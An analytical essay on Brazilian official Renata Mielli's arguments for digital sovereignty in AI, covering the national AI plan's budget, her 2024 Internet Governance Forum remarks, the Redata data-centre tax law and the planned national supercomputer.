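# Renata Mielli's case for digital sovereignty in Brazilian AI

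## Renata Mielli and Brazil's national AI plan

Renata Mielli is a Brazilian journalist who coordinates the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), whose members come from government, business, civil society and academia. She has also been special adviser to the head of the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI), which led Brazil's national AI plan. In debates on AI, she is known for advocating digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control, choose and regulate the digital technology it relies on. She argues that Brazil should depend less on foreign technology companies and build more of its own infrastructure, data, skills and rules, in cooperation with other countries.

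Brazil's national AI plan, the Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA), runs from 2024 to 2028 and calls for about R$23 billion in investment. Its title is "IA para o Bem de Todos" (AI for the good of all). Its budget includes items for much of what Mielli argues for, which show what her proposals would cost and how much of them the government has adopted.

### Mielli's career and posts

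Mielli graduated in social communication from Faculdade Cásper Líbero in 2003, and most of her later posts were in campaigns on communication rights. According to her official NIC.br profile, *Renata Mielli*, she coordinated the Barão de Itararé Alternative Media Studies Center from 2010 to 2023 and the National Forum for the Democratization of Communication from 2016 to 2020. She sat on the communication commission of the National Council of Human Rights for seven years. Until 2023, she also belonged to the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2026), a digital-rights alliance of non-profit and academic organisations that now has 43 members.

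Much of her public work at CGI.br has concerned large social media platforms. After Meta loosened its moderation rules and dropped its partnerships with fact-checkers in January 2025, she criticised the company at a public hearing called by the Attorney General's Office. Congresso em Foco reported that she also expressed concern there that Congress had abandoned the debate on regulation.

Mielli's NIC.br profile lists her as coordinator of CGI.br, special adviser to the minister, and chair of the board of NIC.br, the organisation that carries out CGI.br's decisions. The profile was written when she was still a doctoral student. Jeronymo reported in *Comitê Gestor da Internet no Brasil* (2026) that by 4 December 2026 she had her doctorate and was still coordinating CGI.br. He doesn't mention the other two posts, so it is less certain that she still holds them.

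The adviser's post may in any case end soon. Luciana Santos, the minister Mielli advised, was still in office in early November 2026, when *Nem esperou a Luciana cair* (Queiroz, 2026) discussed the candidates to replace her. According to *Lula quer João Campos no comando de Ciência e Tecnologia* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026), President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva wants João Campos, a former mayor of Recife, to run the ministry in Lula's fourth term. A special adviser serves a particular minister, and new ministers usually bring their own.

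Mielli is an adviser and cannot commit the ministry, so her speeches are decent evidence of how people close to the minister were thinking, but weak evidence of government policy unless the same point also appears in the plan, a decree or the minister's own words. For example, Santos writes of AI solutions in her presentation of the PBIA that "we want to develop them here, by Brazilians and for Brazilians", so readers don't have to infer the government's position on that point from Mielli's speeches.

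### What CGI.br can decide

CGI.br is not a regulator, though some of its members are government officials. *Ata da Reunião de 19 de junho de 2026* (2026), the minutes of a CGI.br meeting that Mielli chaired, lists among the members officials from the ministries of defence, communications and industry and from the telecoms regulator Anatel, alongside representatives of business and non-profit organisations and one internet expert. The scientific community also has seats. Business, the non-profit sector and the scientific community choose their own representatives, but the government publishes the rules for the election, as Bucco reported in *Governo publica regras para eleições de 2026 do CGI.br* (2026).

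The committee mostly produces advice. In July 2026 it issued a technical note to guide Congress on bills about online gender violence, which Bucco covered in *CGI.br traça diretrizes para PLs sobre violência de gênero no ambiente digital* (2026). In September it published 46 guidelines for regulating social networks, which Brasil de Fato covered in *Comitê Gestor da Internet publica diretriz para regular redes sociais* (2026), but neither document binds companies or legislators.

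Mielli told Jeronymo that Brazil has no comprehensive law on the duties of digital platforms, and that the Supreme Court and the Superior Electoral Court have been filling the gap. She wants the state to name a regulator that can check whether companies follow the rules, and she thinks this should come about through public and legislative debate. Her call for a regulator suggests that CGI.br, which she coordinates, cannot do this job itself.

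The committee decides on its own projects, which NIC.br, a non-profit civil body, has carried out since December 2005. CGI.br is also a partner of MCTI and of Fapesp, the São Paulo state research foundation, in 11 applied research centres for AI. Mielli's posts in internet governance therefore give her a platform to speak from and some say over research, but no say over the national AI budget. She became involved in the PBIA through the ministry. CGI.br is not among the institutions that MCTI credits with taking part in the plan, and it is not in the working group that now monitors it.

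### How the government made the plan

Brazil adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and was revising it by 2023. On 7 March 2024 Lula asked the National Council for Science and Technology (CCT) for a new plan. The council, which the president chairs, brings ministers together with scientific societies, universities and industry. An MCTI ordinance then assigned the drafting to a working group under the ministry's executive secretariat. The group had members from the ministry's digital transformation department and the CCT, as well as a special adviser to the minister.

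The final text, MCTI's *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025), identifies the adviser as Renata Vicentini Mielli. It lists her under "Operational Support Working Group" with three senior MCTI officials, ahead of the technical staff. MCTI attributes no action or passage to her, and she is not on the attendance list for the council's discussion of the draft on 23 July 2024. She helped put the plan together, but the evidence does not establish that she was its author.

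The work took four months. In his slides on the plan, Hugo Valadares, a director at the ministry, counts six workshops with 300 participants from 117 institutions, and more than 30 bilateral meetings (Valadares, in *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*). His slides list 22 documents from the council with 289 proposals, while an earlier ministry slide deck, *IA para o Bem de Todos*, lists 38 documents and more than 300 proposals. Both decks give the same number of workshop participants.

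Some council members pressed for more on priorities that Mielli shares. The minutes of the July meeting, MCTI's *Ata da Reunião Ordinária do Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia* (2024), record the foreign ministry's complaint that international cooperation, especially with Latin America and the Caribbean, was not very visible in the draft. Sandra Goulart Almeida, of the Federal University of Minas Gerais, wanted a "sovereign cloud", meaning data storage under national public control, for every area of AI, not only public services. The Brazilian Academy of Sciences asked for an advanced computing network in addition to centralised supercomputers. The planning ministry wanted realistic actions with detailed budgets.

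Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, reported that the council approved the text on 29 July 2024. Lula received it at a national science conference that month. Revision continued for most of another year, and LNCC's *Final Version* (2025), a notice from the national scientific computing laboratory, announced the finished document in June 2025. The July 2024 draft had 62 long-term actions, and the final text has 54. Two of these concern cooperation with other developing countries: one would share Brazilian computing infrastructure with them, and the other would fund joint research with Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa.

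### What the plan would pay for

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to read and produce language. During training, it predicts the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the next prediction slightly better. Training repeats this an enormous number of times, and answering users afterwards takes further calculation. The processing capacity for both is called compute. It comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings of servers with the power and cooling to keep them running. A country may have some of the models, compute and data centres it needs but not others. For example, its data centres may belong to foreign firms, or it may have its own compute but no good model to run on it.

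MCTI considers Brazil's current infrastructure insufficient for developing large AI models. It puts the combined power of the national research supercomputing system at about 6.2 petaflops, or 6.2 quadrillion calculations per second, and counts 168 data centres in Brazil against more than 5,000 in the United States. It also acknowledges that Brazil depends on foreign suppliers for specialised AI hardware.

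The PBIA has two kinds of action. Immediate-impact actions are small projects with quick results, such as software that transcribes telemedicine consultations or identifies pupils at risk of leaving school. These projects may use commercial models adapted to Brazil. The 54 long-term, or "structuring", actions fall under five axes and receive 98% of the funding.

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Budget, 2024–2028 | Share |
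|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate-impact actions | Short projects in health, education, farming and other areas | R$435 million | 2% |
| Axis 1: Infrastructure and AI development | Supercomputers, hardware, datasets, language models, research | R$5.79 billion | 25% |
| Axis 2: Diffusion, training and qualification | AI literacy, scholarships, professional courses | R$1.15 billion | 5% |
| Axis 3: AI for public services | Government AI projects, data systems, sovereign cloud | R$1.76 billion | 8% |
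| Axis 4: AI for business innovation | Industry projects, start-ups, national data centres | R$13.79 billion | 60% |
| Axis 5: Regulation and governance | Guides, research on AI risks, an AI observatory | R$103 million | Under 1% |
| Total | | R$23.03 billion | 100% |

One of Valadares's slides has a total of R$23.23 billion because it allots R$200 million more to public services than the final plan does. Another of his slides matches the final plan, whose figure is the one to use.

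Axis 1 is the closest to Mielli's argument, and at R$5.79 billion out of R$23.03 billion it comes to about a quarter of the plan. The English edition of the final text gives no finer breakdown, but Valadares splits the axis into four programmes:

- **National AI infrastructure, R$3.0 billion.** This covers supercomputers, the networks that connect researchers to them, and partnerships to develop hardware. One machine, which the government wants to rank among the world's five most powerful, accounts for R$1.8 billion.
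- **Data and software, R$1.4 billion.** Some R$1.1 billion of it is for national datasets and language models in Portuguese.
- **Research and development, R$873 million.** The money goes to research institutes, grants and the joint projects with other developing countries.
- **Sustainability and renewable energy, R$500 million.** This pays for efficient power systems in public computing facilities.

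The four programmes add up to R$5.77 billion, which differs slightly from the axis total because of rounding. The captions of Mielli's 2024 speech give dollar amounts for these programmes, and some do not match the plan. For example, they give $105 million for the programme budgeted at R$3.0 billion, which was worth over $500 million at that year's exchange rates.

One action under Axis 4 has a larger budget than all of Axis 1. It provides R$9.1 billion, about 40% of the plan's budget, for AI projects that serve the six "missions" of Nova Indústria Brasil, the industrial policy the government launched in 2024. The missions range from farming and health supplies to defence, and the money comes from two existing financing programmes for industry. MCTI hopes the action will strengthen Brazil's software companies, but the action's description does not require the projects to use Brazilian models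 or cloud services. A factory could presumably use the money to build a system on an American model and still count as a success for the plan.

More than a quarter of the PBIA has to do with sovereignty. The sovereign cloud, under Axis 3, has a budget of R$1 billion, and Axis 4 includes R$2.3 billion for data centres in Brazil. Adding these to Axis 1 brings the total for infrastructure and development to roughly R$9.1 billion, about the same as the budget for the one industry action. It is harder to judge how much control over technology that money would buy, particularly for the data centres.

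Only part of the R$23 billion is public spending. According to Valadares, R$12.72 billion, or 55%, is credit that borrowers must repay. Another R$5.57 billion is non-repayable money from the FNDCT, the national fund for science and technology. The ordinary federal budget is projected to supply R$2.9 billion, subject to confirmation each year, and most of the rest comes from private companies and state-owned enterprises.

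Lending was the first part of the plan to get under way. By the time of Valadares's presentation in 2025, Finep, the federal innovation agency, had paid out R$5.7 billion in loans for 787 AI projects. Overall, the government had delivered or started 31% of the plan's actions. Support for large models in Portuguese and the national software that Brazilian AI systems would run on were both still waiting for approval of the science fund's annual investment plan.

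## Mielli's argument against technological dependence

Mielli spoke in Riyadh on 16 December 2024 at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, and explained why Brazil should pay for its own AI. She was on a panel about states and digital sovereignty, and the moderator asked her how the PBIA related to the subject. Her trip report, *Relatório de Viagem* (Mielli, 2024), lists her as representing MCTI, and she told the audience she was describing how the Brazilian government saw the problem. The argument is therefore partly hers and partly the ministry's, and she didn't always separate the two.

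Two transcripts of the session exist, and both contain errors. The fuller one, Digital Watch's *WS #43 States and Digital Sovereignty* (2024), has "national strategy autonomy" at one point in Mielli's remarks, where the live captions, IGF's *WS43 States and Digital Sovereignty* (2024), have "national technology autonomy". She probably said "strategic autonomy". Her reasoning is clear enough in both transcripts, but neither is reliable for her exact words.

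### How countries become dependent

Mielli began by calling it obvious that people now work, trade and take part in cultural life through digital technology. Countries that master the technology therefore gain power over countries that only use it. She divided the world into producers and consumers of digital technology and said this division was Brazil's main concern.

Mielli argues that large platforms have made long-standing inequalities between countries much worse. A platform is an intermediary between its users. An online marketplace matches buyers with sellers, for example, and a social network determines which posts a reader sees. The companies that run the largest platforms have moved into many other businesses, and Mielli said that they now hold all the infrastructure and knowledge behind AI. "All" is too strong, since Brazil has its own AI researchers and research supercomputers.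 But in *Soberania Digital no Brasil*, a discussion paper for MCTI, Belli (2026) also finds that computing capacity is concentrated in a few global companies.

Mielli concluded that the gap is widening, particularly for the Global South (Latin America, Africa and much of Asia), which as a group has less wealth and technological power. She gave no figures for this trend, and MCTI's comparison of Brazilian and American data centres shows that the gap is large, but not that it is growing. Mielli also warned that AI would become another cause of inequality unless its developers aimed to reduce inequality from the start.

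Mielli said little about how dependence harms a country that can buy what it needs. Luca Belli, a law professor at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio de Janeiro, is more specific in his paper. He writes that prices rise, a supplier may interrupt its service, and a foreign government may use the dependence to coerce the buyer. Regulators also lose control over industries that run on automated services, he argues. The paper carries a disclaimer that these are Belli's views and not necessarily the ministry's.

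The division into producers and consumers is rougher than Mielli made it sound. Brazil runs Pix, a successful public instant-payment system, but imports servers and chips. Most countries likewise produce some technology and buy the rest. How much a purchase exposes a country depends largely on how hard the supplier is to replace. A city that buys foreign laptops can change brands next year, but a health ministry that has built its records system on one company's cloud may need years to move. Mielli's argument is strongest for purchases like the ministry's.

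### Capacity and authority

Mielli defines digital sovereignty to mean that a country can develop digital tools and AI with its own infrastructure, datasets, workforce and businesses. It can also regulate technology and decide independently on its "own digital and AI path". She said the purpose is inclusive growth and sustainable development. In the same talk, she asked the state to promote national technologies and regulate the use of foreign ones.

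She didn't explain why a country needs both authority and capacity, but an example makes the reason fairly clear. Suppose Brazilian clinics transcribe their consultations with an American company's model. If Brazil has authority but no capacity, it can order the company to disclose how it handles patients' records. But if the company refuses and threatens to leave, the regulator must back down or let the clinics lose the service. A Brazilian alternative would make the order easier to enforce. A local firm could build that alternative if Brazil had the capacity, but without authority, Brazil couldn't stop that firm or its foreign rivals from misusing the records.

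Mielli's idea of capacity includes people as well as machines. She wants lifelong digital training for young and old, in cities and the countryside, and mobile phones that are cheap and good enough to run AI applications. She also wants Brazil to develop its own security and privacy technology.

Most of the PBIA's budget is for capacity, with very little for regulation. This split is weaker evidence of the government's priorities than it seems, because writing rules costs far less than building supercomputers and much of Brazil's platform policy lies outside the plan. In September 2026, João Brant, the government's secretary for digital policies, made a similar case for both building capacity and regulating, telling Bitencourt (2026), in *Soberania digital vai muito além da agenda regulatória*, that digital sovereignty goes far beyond regulation.

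Cesarino and Arruda (2025) doubt that regulation can keep up at all. In *Da regulação de plataformas à soberania digital*, they argue that problems with platforms accumulated faster than Brazil could adapt its rules, until events overtook the regulatory agenda. If they are right, Brazil has more reason to build capacity, as Mielli wants, but the authority in her definition will be harder to obtain than her talk suggests.

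### Rules for foreign platforms and AI tools

Most of the platforms and AI tools that Brazilians use are foreign, so Mielli wants rules for how the companies behind them operate in Brazil. She asked for transparency duties covering their systems and for detailed information on anything with economic, social or political effects. She also mentioned "conduct adjustment" mechanisms. She probably meant the agreements of that name that Brazilian prosecutors often use to settle with companies, in which the company promises to change a practice.

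Transparency matters for enforcement because a regulator can't tell whether a company is breaking a rule without seeing what the company's system does. To enforce a ban on promoting fraudulent advertisements, for example, officials would need to know which advertisements a social network showed, to whom and how often, and only the company has those records. The same is true of an AI tool that sorts job applications or answers questions about an election.

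Mielli didn't say in Riyadh which body should receive the information, how detailed it should be or what penalty a company would face for withholding it. Her later call for a named regulator addresses part of this.

The government has meanwhile acted without a comprehensive law. Dias (2026) writes in *Brazil’s Presidential Candidates Give Digital Sovereignty Many Meanings* that Lula issued decrees that updated the rules under the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's internet bill of rights, and strengthened enforcement against platforms. His government also expanded protections for children online.

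Dias reports that the US Trade Representative pointed to Pix and Brazil's platform rules in 2025 as examples of unfair treatment of American firms. In 2026 President Donald Trump announced tariffs of 25% on Brazilian exports. Mielli's argument suggests that a country with more technology of its own will be freer to set its own rules. That may be true when the threat comes from a supplier, but a Brazilian language model would do little to relieve the pressure of a tariff on exports.

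### Sovereignty through cooperation

Brazil chaired the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2024. Mielli told the forum that Brazil had used the presidency to raise the gap between producers and consumers of technology. AI was one of four priorities in the G20's working group on the digital economy. The others were:

- **Meaningful connectivity:** internet access that is fast and stable enough to be useful, on a suitable device and with enough data.
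- **Digital public infrastructure:** shared systems, such as digital identity or payments, on which governments and companies can build services.
- **Information integrity:** the reliability of the information that people find online.

The work on AI produced a toolkit, made with UNESCO, for assessing how ready a country is for AI, and a document mapping how governments use AI in public services. Mielli presented both as contributions of the Brazilian presidency, so they did not bind the other members. They may help a government see what it lacks, but they don't supply chips, money or trained staff.

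In her closing remarks she went further and said, "Without cooperation, we are not going to achieve sovereignty." She thinks countries with different strengths could gain autonomy faster and more effectively through regional arrangements in which they complement one another. For instance, one country might offer cheap renewable power for a shared computing centre, and another its researchers or public health data.

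Mielli speaks of "a greater or lesser degree of autonomy" to make choices, which leaves room for foreign suppliers. Belli likewise rejects self-sufficiency, which he calls digital autarky. Brazil couldn't make everything it uses at any realistic cost. Belli points out that advanced chips are largely made in Taiwan, memory chips come from South Korea, American companies dominate the cloud, and European companies control the machines that print circuits onto chips. Not even the United States makes all of this alone.

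Cooperation also brings dependence. An audience member in Riyadh asked how a country might use shared regional infrastructure as a weapon against its neighbours, and Mielli did not address the question in her closing remarks. Ekaterine Imedadze, a telecoms commissioner from Georgia, replied that countries with very different politics would have to agree on common rules. She said Georgia had chosen to follow the EU's data protection framework. Georgia may gain better connections and more investment this way, but it has given up some authority by accepting rules that other governments wrote.

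Brazil is much larger than Georgia and would have more say over any Latin American rules. But a supercomputer in Brazil is still foreign infrastructure for Uruguay or Paraguay, so Mielli's argument gives them the same reason to be wary of it that Brazil has to be wary of American cloud services. A regional scheme would need guarantees of access that Brazil could not withdraw at will.

### BRICS, the UN and the AI summits

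The Brazilian government has made a similar argument abroad. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, said that AI controlled by a few actors could have serious consequences for democracy, and he asked for proper representation of developing countries, O Mundo Diplomático reported. That year Brazil also chaired BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Russia, India, China and South Africa. In a note before the group's summit, quoted by the South China Morning Post, Brazil promised work on "sovereign AI ecosystems" that would reflect the world's languages and cultures.

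In July 2025, BRICS leaders declared that global AI governance should respect sovereignty, operate under national rules and the UN Charter, and address the needs of the Global South. They also backed open-source AI and technology sharing, according to Cardoso (2025) in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*. Anyone may inspect, change and run open-source software on their own machines, which makes it easier to leave a supplier.

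All this fits Mielli's argument, but it is the position of governments, and her own view of BRICS or of the AI summits is hard to find. Her involvement with the UN is better documented. In Riyadh she held talks with governments, companies and civil society about the UN's twenty-year review of its internet goals, the Global Digital Compact and the future of the forum. In June 2025 she joined another forum panel, IGF's *WS 343 Revamping decision making in digital governance* (2025), on how the UN's internet process should work.

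### What Mielli has added since 2024

Her later statements are mostly about regulation. The clearest addition is her call for a named regulator. She also criticized Meta at the January 2025 hearing, applying her general case for rules to a particular firm.

She has also argued for a larger state role in developing technology than she did in Riyadh, where she talked mainly about the state supporting national technology through public policy. In MLex's *Brazil needs its own solutions to shield teens online, official says*, an undated report that was online by March 2026, she argues that technological solutions to protect minors must initially come from the government, which leaves room for companies to take over later.

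There is no sign that she has changed her definition. CGI.br has a thematic chamber on digital sovereignty that brings together four sectors to discuss AI, infrastructure and technological autonomy. Insper's *Câmara temática do CGI.br amplia debate sobre soberania digital* (2026) reports that Rodolfo Avelino, who moderated the Riyadh panel, coordinates the chamber.

### Whether the definition rules anything out

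Critics of digital sovereignty often complain that the term is elastic. Min Jiang, a communication scholar who spoke before Mielli in Riyadh, described seven versions of it:

| Version | What its supporters want |
|---|---|
| State | National control over infrastructure, data and services. Pix is an example, and so is RuNet, Russia's effort to isolate its internet |
| Supranational | Common rules and infrastructure for a group of countries, such as the EU |
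| Network | A decentralised, interoperable internet that governments do not control |
| Corporate | Freedom for technology companies to run digital markets and set norms |
| Personal | Control by individuals over their digital identities |
| Postcolonial | Ownership and control for formerly colonised nations |
| Common | Community management of shared resources, such as free software |

These versions conflict, since a government that can read every citizen's messages gains control at its citizens' expense. Jiang still thinks the term is useful because it draws attention to who holds power over technology. She also recalled that when poorer countries called for "information sovereignty" in the 1970s, the United States and Britain dismissed this as a pretext for censorship. Mielli's definition mostly follows the state version, with elements of the supranational and postcolonial ones. She wants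 rules that protect human rights, but she lists them among her policies and not in her definition, so a repressive government with good engineers could largely satisfy the definition.

Candidates in Brazil's 2026 presidential election used "sovereignty" to describe different policies. Dias found that all five leading candidates claimed to defend it. Lula's platform promised sovereign computing infrastructure run by Brazilian institutions and democratic regulation of platforms and AI. His main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, defined sovereignty as a country's ability to run its own affairs, legislate for itself and protect its territory. Bolsonaro also promised that Brazil would develop and produce technology as well as consume it, a contrast very close to Mielli's own. Yet he proposed to repeal much of the recent platform regulation, and told an American conservative conference that Brazil could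 end US dependence on China for critical minerals.

Mielli would presumably oppose that programme, but her definition doesn't clearly exclude it. It requires that a country be able to regulate independently, and a country that freely chooses light regulation still has that ability. If it repealed the same rules to escape a tariff, it would not be acting independently. Applying the definition therefore requires knowing why a government made its choice, and governments seldom admit that they yielded to pressure.

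Mielli's definition excludes isolation, because she makes cooperation essential. It also excludes a policy of regulating foreign companies while building nothing, and an AI industry that operates under rules set abroad. It is much less helpful with the decisions that a ministry faces. "Own infrastructure" could mean machines on Brazilian soil, machines that Brazilian companies own or machines that the state runs. When Lula signed the Redata law on tax breaks for data centres in September 2026, the government called it a matter of sovereignty because 60% of Brazil's data was abroad, which assumes that sovereignty depends on where data is held. Nina da Hora made a related complaint that July in *Soberania digital*, writing that the term is everywhere but the debate is almost always superficial (da Hora, 2026).

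In August 2026, campaigners in the Rede pela Soberania Digital, a digital sovereignty network, launched a stricter proposal of ten commitments for candidates. *Decálogo leva à eleição proposta para reduzir dependência tecnológica do Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) describes it as an attempt to identify, measure and reduce dependence. The commitments include national control of critical data and a preference for free software in government purchasing, so an official could check a contract against them. *Índice de soberania digital* (Silveira and Xiong, 2025) had already proposed an index of digital sovereignty and applied it to Brazil.

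Lula's victory has made the question more pressing. Görgen and Cravo (2026), in *Soberania digital*, see his re-election as a chance to carry out the whole digital agenda, and the government will have to decide which projects belong to it. Belli's paper offers a workable test by tying control over digital assets to four abilities: to understand how they work, to choose freely among technologies, to develop alternatives and to enforce national law. These are close to what Mielli asks for and easier to apply to a single project. A foreign company's data centre in Brazil, for example, would add to sovereignty only if it improved at least one of them.

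## Whether computing capacity in Brazil gives Brazil control

Mielli asked in Riyadh for sovereign digital infrastructure built through public policy. Her leading example was the PBIA's planned supercomputer. Her argument applies more easily to a public machine run by a national laboratory than to private data centres, whose owners now get tax breaks from the government through Redata. Mielli seems to have made no public statement on Redata or on foreign-owned data centres in general, so neither side of that dispute can count her as a supporter.

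### How much computing Brazil has

Brazil has about 1% of the world's data centres, half of Latin America's total, but only 0.2% of the world's computing power. Fabro Steibel, director of the civil-society organisation ITS Rio, gave these figures at a UN forum session in June 2025, according to the captions in IGF's *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025). If he is right, the average Brazilian data centre has about a fifth of the computing power of the average data centre worldwide, so counting data centres overstates Brazil's computing capacity. Most of Brazil's data centres are in the Southeast, according to Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026).

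It is hard to find a reliable figure for how many data centres in Brazil are foreign-owned. *Mapping the digital infrastructure in Brazil*, by Brandão and Lins, presents notes for a study of the sector and was published through NIC.br's research centre. Some large operators are foreign. The American company Equinix runs sites in Brazil, and Digital Realty, also American, bought the Brazilian operator Ascenty in 2018.

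Who owns the building is also a poor indicator of who controls the computing capacity, because many operators rent space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own servers. A Brazilian landlord's main tenant may be an American cloud company.

### Who decides what in a foreign data centre

Suppose an American company builds a data centre in the Northeast of Brazil and fills it with imported AI chips. A Brazilian hospital rents capacity there to store patients' records and run a language model. Several different parties can now affect the hospital's service:

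| Layer | Who decides | What Brazil can do |
|---|---|---|
| Land and energy | Brazilian authorities, through permits and grid rules | Refuse the project, move it, or limit its water and power use |
| Building | The company, under Brazilian law | Inspect it and tax it |
| Chips | The chip maker and its home government | Tax imports, favour other suppliers, fund its own designs |
| Cloud software | The company that owns the software | Set security and data rules, pay for alternatives |
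| Operator | The American company, which chooses customers and prices | Attach conditions to tax breaks, enforce competition law |
| Governing law | Brazil, but also the United States | Enforce its own law, without being able to cancel the American one |

Brazil has the most power over land and energy and the least over chips. If the United States banned exports of AI chips to Brazil, the chips already installed in a data center there would keep working, but its operator couldn't replace them as they failed or became obsolete. The software is a more immediate risk because whoever runs the cloud system can usually change it, raise its price or close a customer's account from another country.

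Brazilian data protection law covers the hospital's records, and a Brazilian judge can fine the company's local subsidiary or send officers to the site. But the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities order an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. Moving the records from Virginia to Brazil would strengthen Brazil's legal position, though US authorities could still order the provider to hand them over.

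So the data centre at least partly passes Belli's test on enforcing national law, but it does little for the other abilities he lists. It doesn't help the hospital understand its cloud provider any better, and it gives the hospital another option only if the new company competes with the existing supplier.

The Rio Grande do Sul state legislature came to a similar view. Its *Relatório Final SUBDATA* (2026) concludes that data centres in Brazil do not solve the problem of digital sovereignty, which also involves advanced semiconductors and platforms.

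The government also has a project for the chip layer. Vilela (2026) reported in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* that Instituto Eldorado in Campinas will work with partners in Barcelona on chips that use RISC-V, an open standard for the basic commands a processor carries out. Designers can use it without a licence from a foreign owner. MCTI expects development to take 10 to 15 years and involve about 70 countries. A Brazilian design would still have to be manufactured, and the most advanced chip factories are abroad.

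### The terms of Redata

Redata began as Provisional Measure 1,318 of 2025. A provisional measure takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it, and Congress never voted on this one. José Guimarães, then the government's leader in the lower house, put its content into an ordinary bill. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 278, de 2026* (2026) records that the Senate approved the bill on 1 September 2026 and Lula signed it on 15 September. It is now Law 15,504.

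The law suspends import duty and several other federal taxes on data centre equipment for five years. The government expects to give up about R$5.2 billion in revenue in 2026 and R$1 billion in each of the next two years. The total of about R$7.2 billion is more than the PBIA's entire budget for infrastructure and AI development. The actual loss may be smaller, because the law came into force late in 2026 and some of the equipment would not have been imported at the full tax rate.

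In return, companies accept conditions, which BMA's *Redata* (2026), a law firm's note on the final bill, sets out:

- **Domestic supply:** at least 10% of the computing capacity installed with the tax break must go to the Brazilian market. The company may not export it or use it itself, even if no Brazilian customer wants it.
- **Research:** the company must invest 2% of the value of the tax-free equipment in Brazilian research and development.
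- **Energy:** all electricity must come from renewable or "low-emission" sources.
- **Water:** the site may use no more than 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour.

A company can also avoid the domestic supply rule by investing another 10% of the equipment's value in research. For example, a company that brings in R$10 billion of servers must either invest R$200 million in research and reserve a tenth of its capacity for the domestic market, or invest R$1.2 billion in research and reserve none. In the North, Northeast and Centre-West, the standard research and supply commitments are a fifth lower.

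The domestic supply rule is the only one of these that directly affects who can use the machines, but it does little for sovereignty. The other 90% of the capacity may serve customers abroad. The condition, as BMA reproduces it, also does not require the Brazilian customers to be Brazilian-owned, so the local branch of a foreign bank would presumably qualify. Nor does it set the price customers pay. The research money could do more for Brazil's control over technology, depending on which projects receive it.

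### Whether Redata deepens dependence

Supporters of Redata mostly point to investment. *Uma decisão estratégica que o Brasil não pode mais adiar* (2026), an appeal by parliamentary caucuses and business groups, promises billions of reais in projects. It cites UN trade figures in which data centres make up a fifth of the value of greenfield projects, which are built from scratch. Brasscom, an association of technology companies, wrote in its *Carta Aberta ReData* (2026) that Brazil was losing jobs and technological capacity to other countries. The association also hoped the law would open the way for states to cut their own tax on data centre equipment by up to 90%.

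Local capacity has practical benefits whoever owns it. Responses reach Brazilian users faster, and a service hosted in Brazil is less vulnerable to undersea cable breaks. Technicians who install and maintain the equipment learn skills they can take to a Brazilian employer.

But the business case and the government's sovereignty case have different goals. The government wants Brazilian data held abroad to return to Brazil. Brasscom's earlier manifesto, *Pela aprovação do REDATA* (2025), describes the regime as a way to attract other countries' computing operations to Brazil and export the results. A data centre that trains models for a company in California would meet Brasscom's goal but bring back hardly any Brazilian data.

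Critics see the tax break as unfairly favouring the companies Brazil already depends on. Antonio Martins, in an article carried by IHU (2025), attacked the finance minister for offering American technology companies tax exemptions and cheap water and energy months before Redata existed in law. Idec, a consumer institute, objects to calling such companies' data centres a form of digital sovereignty. Its study, *Não somos quintal de data centers* ("We are not a backyard for data centres"), connects this language to "data colonialism", the idea that companies take data much as colonial powers took land and resources.

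The government's planned policy goes beyond attracting data centres. Slides from the IX Fórum, a Brazilian conference on internet infrastructure, list local suppliers and national sovereignty over data among its principles. Redata's conditions advance these two goals only slightly, so the critics are right that the regime by itself leaves Brazil dependent. It is less clear whether the regime makes Brazil more dependent. A Brazilian company that already rents servers in the United States is no more dependent when its American supplier opens a site in Brazil. Dependence increases if the subsidised site undercuts a Brazilian competitor, or if a public agency starts using the site and then can't easily switch.

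The digital-rights organisation Coding Rights raises a separate complaint about the local effects of data centres. In *Política Nacional de Data Centers Eixo Conectividade e Infraestrutura* (2025), it asks for objective figures on water, energy, public investment, electricity prices and carbon emissions, and for a standard way of reporting pollution and its effects on health.

Water should be a minor problem at sites that obey Redata. Servers that draw 100 megawatts all year use 876 million kilowatt-hours, so Redata's limit would allow their data centre about 44 million litres of water, the household use of around 800 people at 150 litres a day each. But this measure usually excludes water used to generate the electricity, and data centres outside Redata don't have to meet the limit.

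Energy is a more serious concern. BMA cites official projections that data centres in Brazil will demand 5.6 gigawatts by 2030 and 20 gigawatts within ten years. The Senate also removed the text's definition of "low-emission", which may let natural gas qualify. The energy minister, Alexandre Silveira, said the day after the vote that he wanted gas included. In early September his ministry still had to write the rules and had no deadline.

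Keeping data centres out has drawbacks too. The Rio Grande do Sul lawmakers argue that if Brazilians keep demanding computing power, the work may move to countries with dirtier electricity and looser rules. This is a fair point about Brazil's own demand, but it doesn't help a town burdened by data centres that serve foreign customers.

### Where the supercomputer stands

The government has a site for the supercomputer but no supplier. On 20 August 2026 Lula announced that it would go to a science park in Macaíba, near Natal in the Northeast, a region with plentiful wind power. LNCC will run it for universities, companies and public bodies. Vilela gives its planned capacity as 7,200 petaflops, against 27 for Santos Dumont, currently Brazil's most powerful machine. On these figures the new machine would be about 270 times faster, but the real gap could be much smaller, because computers do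 more calculations per second when they use less precise numbers and the announcement doesn't specify the precision.

The government has already scaled back its plans for a supercomputer. The PBIA budgeted R$1.8 billion for a machine in the world's top five, but the tender is for R$959 million, and Luciana Santos, the science minister, now promises one in the top ten. Santos also said the machine would reduce the 60% of Brazilian processing that takes place abroad. It could move some AI work to Brazil, but much of that processing is presumably of ordinary business data, such as shop orders and payroll, which companies would not run on a supercomputer for training AI models.

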